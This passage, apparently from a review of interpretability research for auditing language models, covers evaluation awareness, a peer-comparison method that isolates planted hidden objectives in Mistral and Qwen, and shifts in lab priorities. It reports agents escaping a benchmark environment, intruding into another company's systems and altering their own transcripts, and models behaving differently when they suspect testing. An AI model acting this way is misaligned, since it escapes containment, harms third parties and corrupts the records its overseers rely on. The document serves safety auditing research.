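The tool may be more useful when the hidden behaviour appears only outside tests. In one test of destructive coding, Anthropic found signs in 16% of cases that the model suspected it was being evaluated, although it never wrote this, compared with under 1% of real conversations on Claude's website. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the measured suspicion. An auditor can use these measurements to judge whether a model's good behaviour in a test is likely to continue in real use.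 The percentages are useful only for comparison, because they don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

### Comparing a model with its peers

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, describe a way to look for what is unusual about a model. They trained one set of features on the activations of four models from different developers. To audit a fifth model, they run all five on the same text and fit a linear map $D$ from the shared features $z_A$ to the new model's activations $h$. The part the map can't reproduce is the residual:

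$$r = h - D z_A.$$

They then train an SAE on the residuals. Its features should represent what the new model does and the other four don't, without the many features for grammar and common topics that all five share. This comes closer to describing the whole model than anything in AuditBench, but it describes the model only on text the auditor chose.

Wu and Che tested the method on versions of Mistral and Qwen that promoted a fictional dessert, defended ancient astronomy or advocated the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the residual features by how much more active each was in conversations that showed the planted behaviour than in ordinary ones. A feature for the planted objective came first in all six runs. On Mistral, the highest-ranked feature for the objective came twelfth with an ordinary SAE and ninth with a tool that compares two models. Suppressing the top residual features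 reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of test answers to zero, although the answers could become generic.

The ranking needs conversations in which the behaviour has already appeared, so this experiment shows that the method can isolate a known behaviour, not that it can find an unknown one. If all the reference models share a problem, it will look normal.

The method also picked out features in the unmodified Qwen model for emergency powers, limits on the media and law-and-order arguments. Suppressing these features reduced the share of answers to social questions with a law-and-order framing from 100% to 42%. This result is more realistic than the others because nobody planted the behaviour. But Wu and Che note that the four reference models were all trained in the West, so the difference may just reflect where the models came from.

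### What laboratories have concluded

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027. Since then, two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain models fully.

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing practical safety problems and measuring progress on them. They believe this approach has already proved more promising. One of their examples is Anthropic's work on steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it no longer acts as if it were in a test. They also say most existing techniques struggle with large models that act in complex environments and reason at length.

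In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR's report does not mention interpretability, and the investigators couldn't query the main model. The agents had also tried to alter their transcripts, and METR found small successful changes in roughly 7% of those it evaluated.

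Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly been working on a long-term effort to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses tools that do this in run-time monitors, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

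Lindsey also cites the growing need for forensic work and the worry that written reasoning is becoming less informative. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The new priorities also include predicting how training will affect a model's alignment, so the team hasn't limited itself to explaining failures after they happen.

Auditing tools have so far produced results that developers can use by explaining single decisions, which is a reason to favour that approach today. This success doesn't show that such explanations can replace an account of the model's whole policy.

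### The case for continuing

Some researchers think the pessimism about complete accounts is based on a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence when they concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. That was the standard view for years, and it meant that researchers had to untangle the concepts with a tool such as an SAE.

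Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the model's design and weak tools for studying it. After later improvements to the design, with the model's size and training data unchanged, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He says researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and he presents the broader argument as a working hypothesis.

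If he is right, auditors could study the network itself and avoid the errors a replacement model introduces. Methods that split up the weights, such as VPD, might also be less necessary. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises further evidence from Goodfire. In models that use only some of their parts on each token, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased the loss by only 2.9%. Automated descriptions of when neurons fire also helped predict their behaviour.

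According to the same post, one original aim of this research was to predict problems before anyone encountered them. Clean neurons would help with that, but a description of a neuron based on the text that activates it would miss any trigger absent from that text. Researchers would also need to work out from the weights what else could activate the neuron, as WeightLens does for some single tokens.
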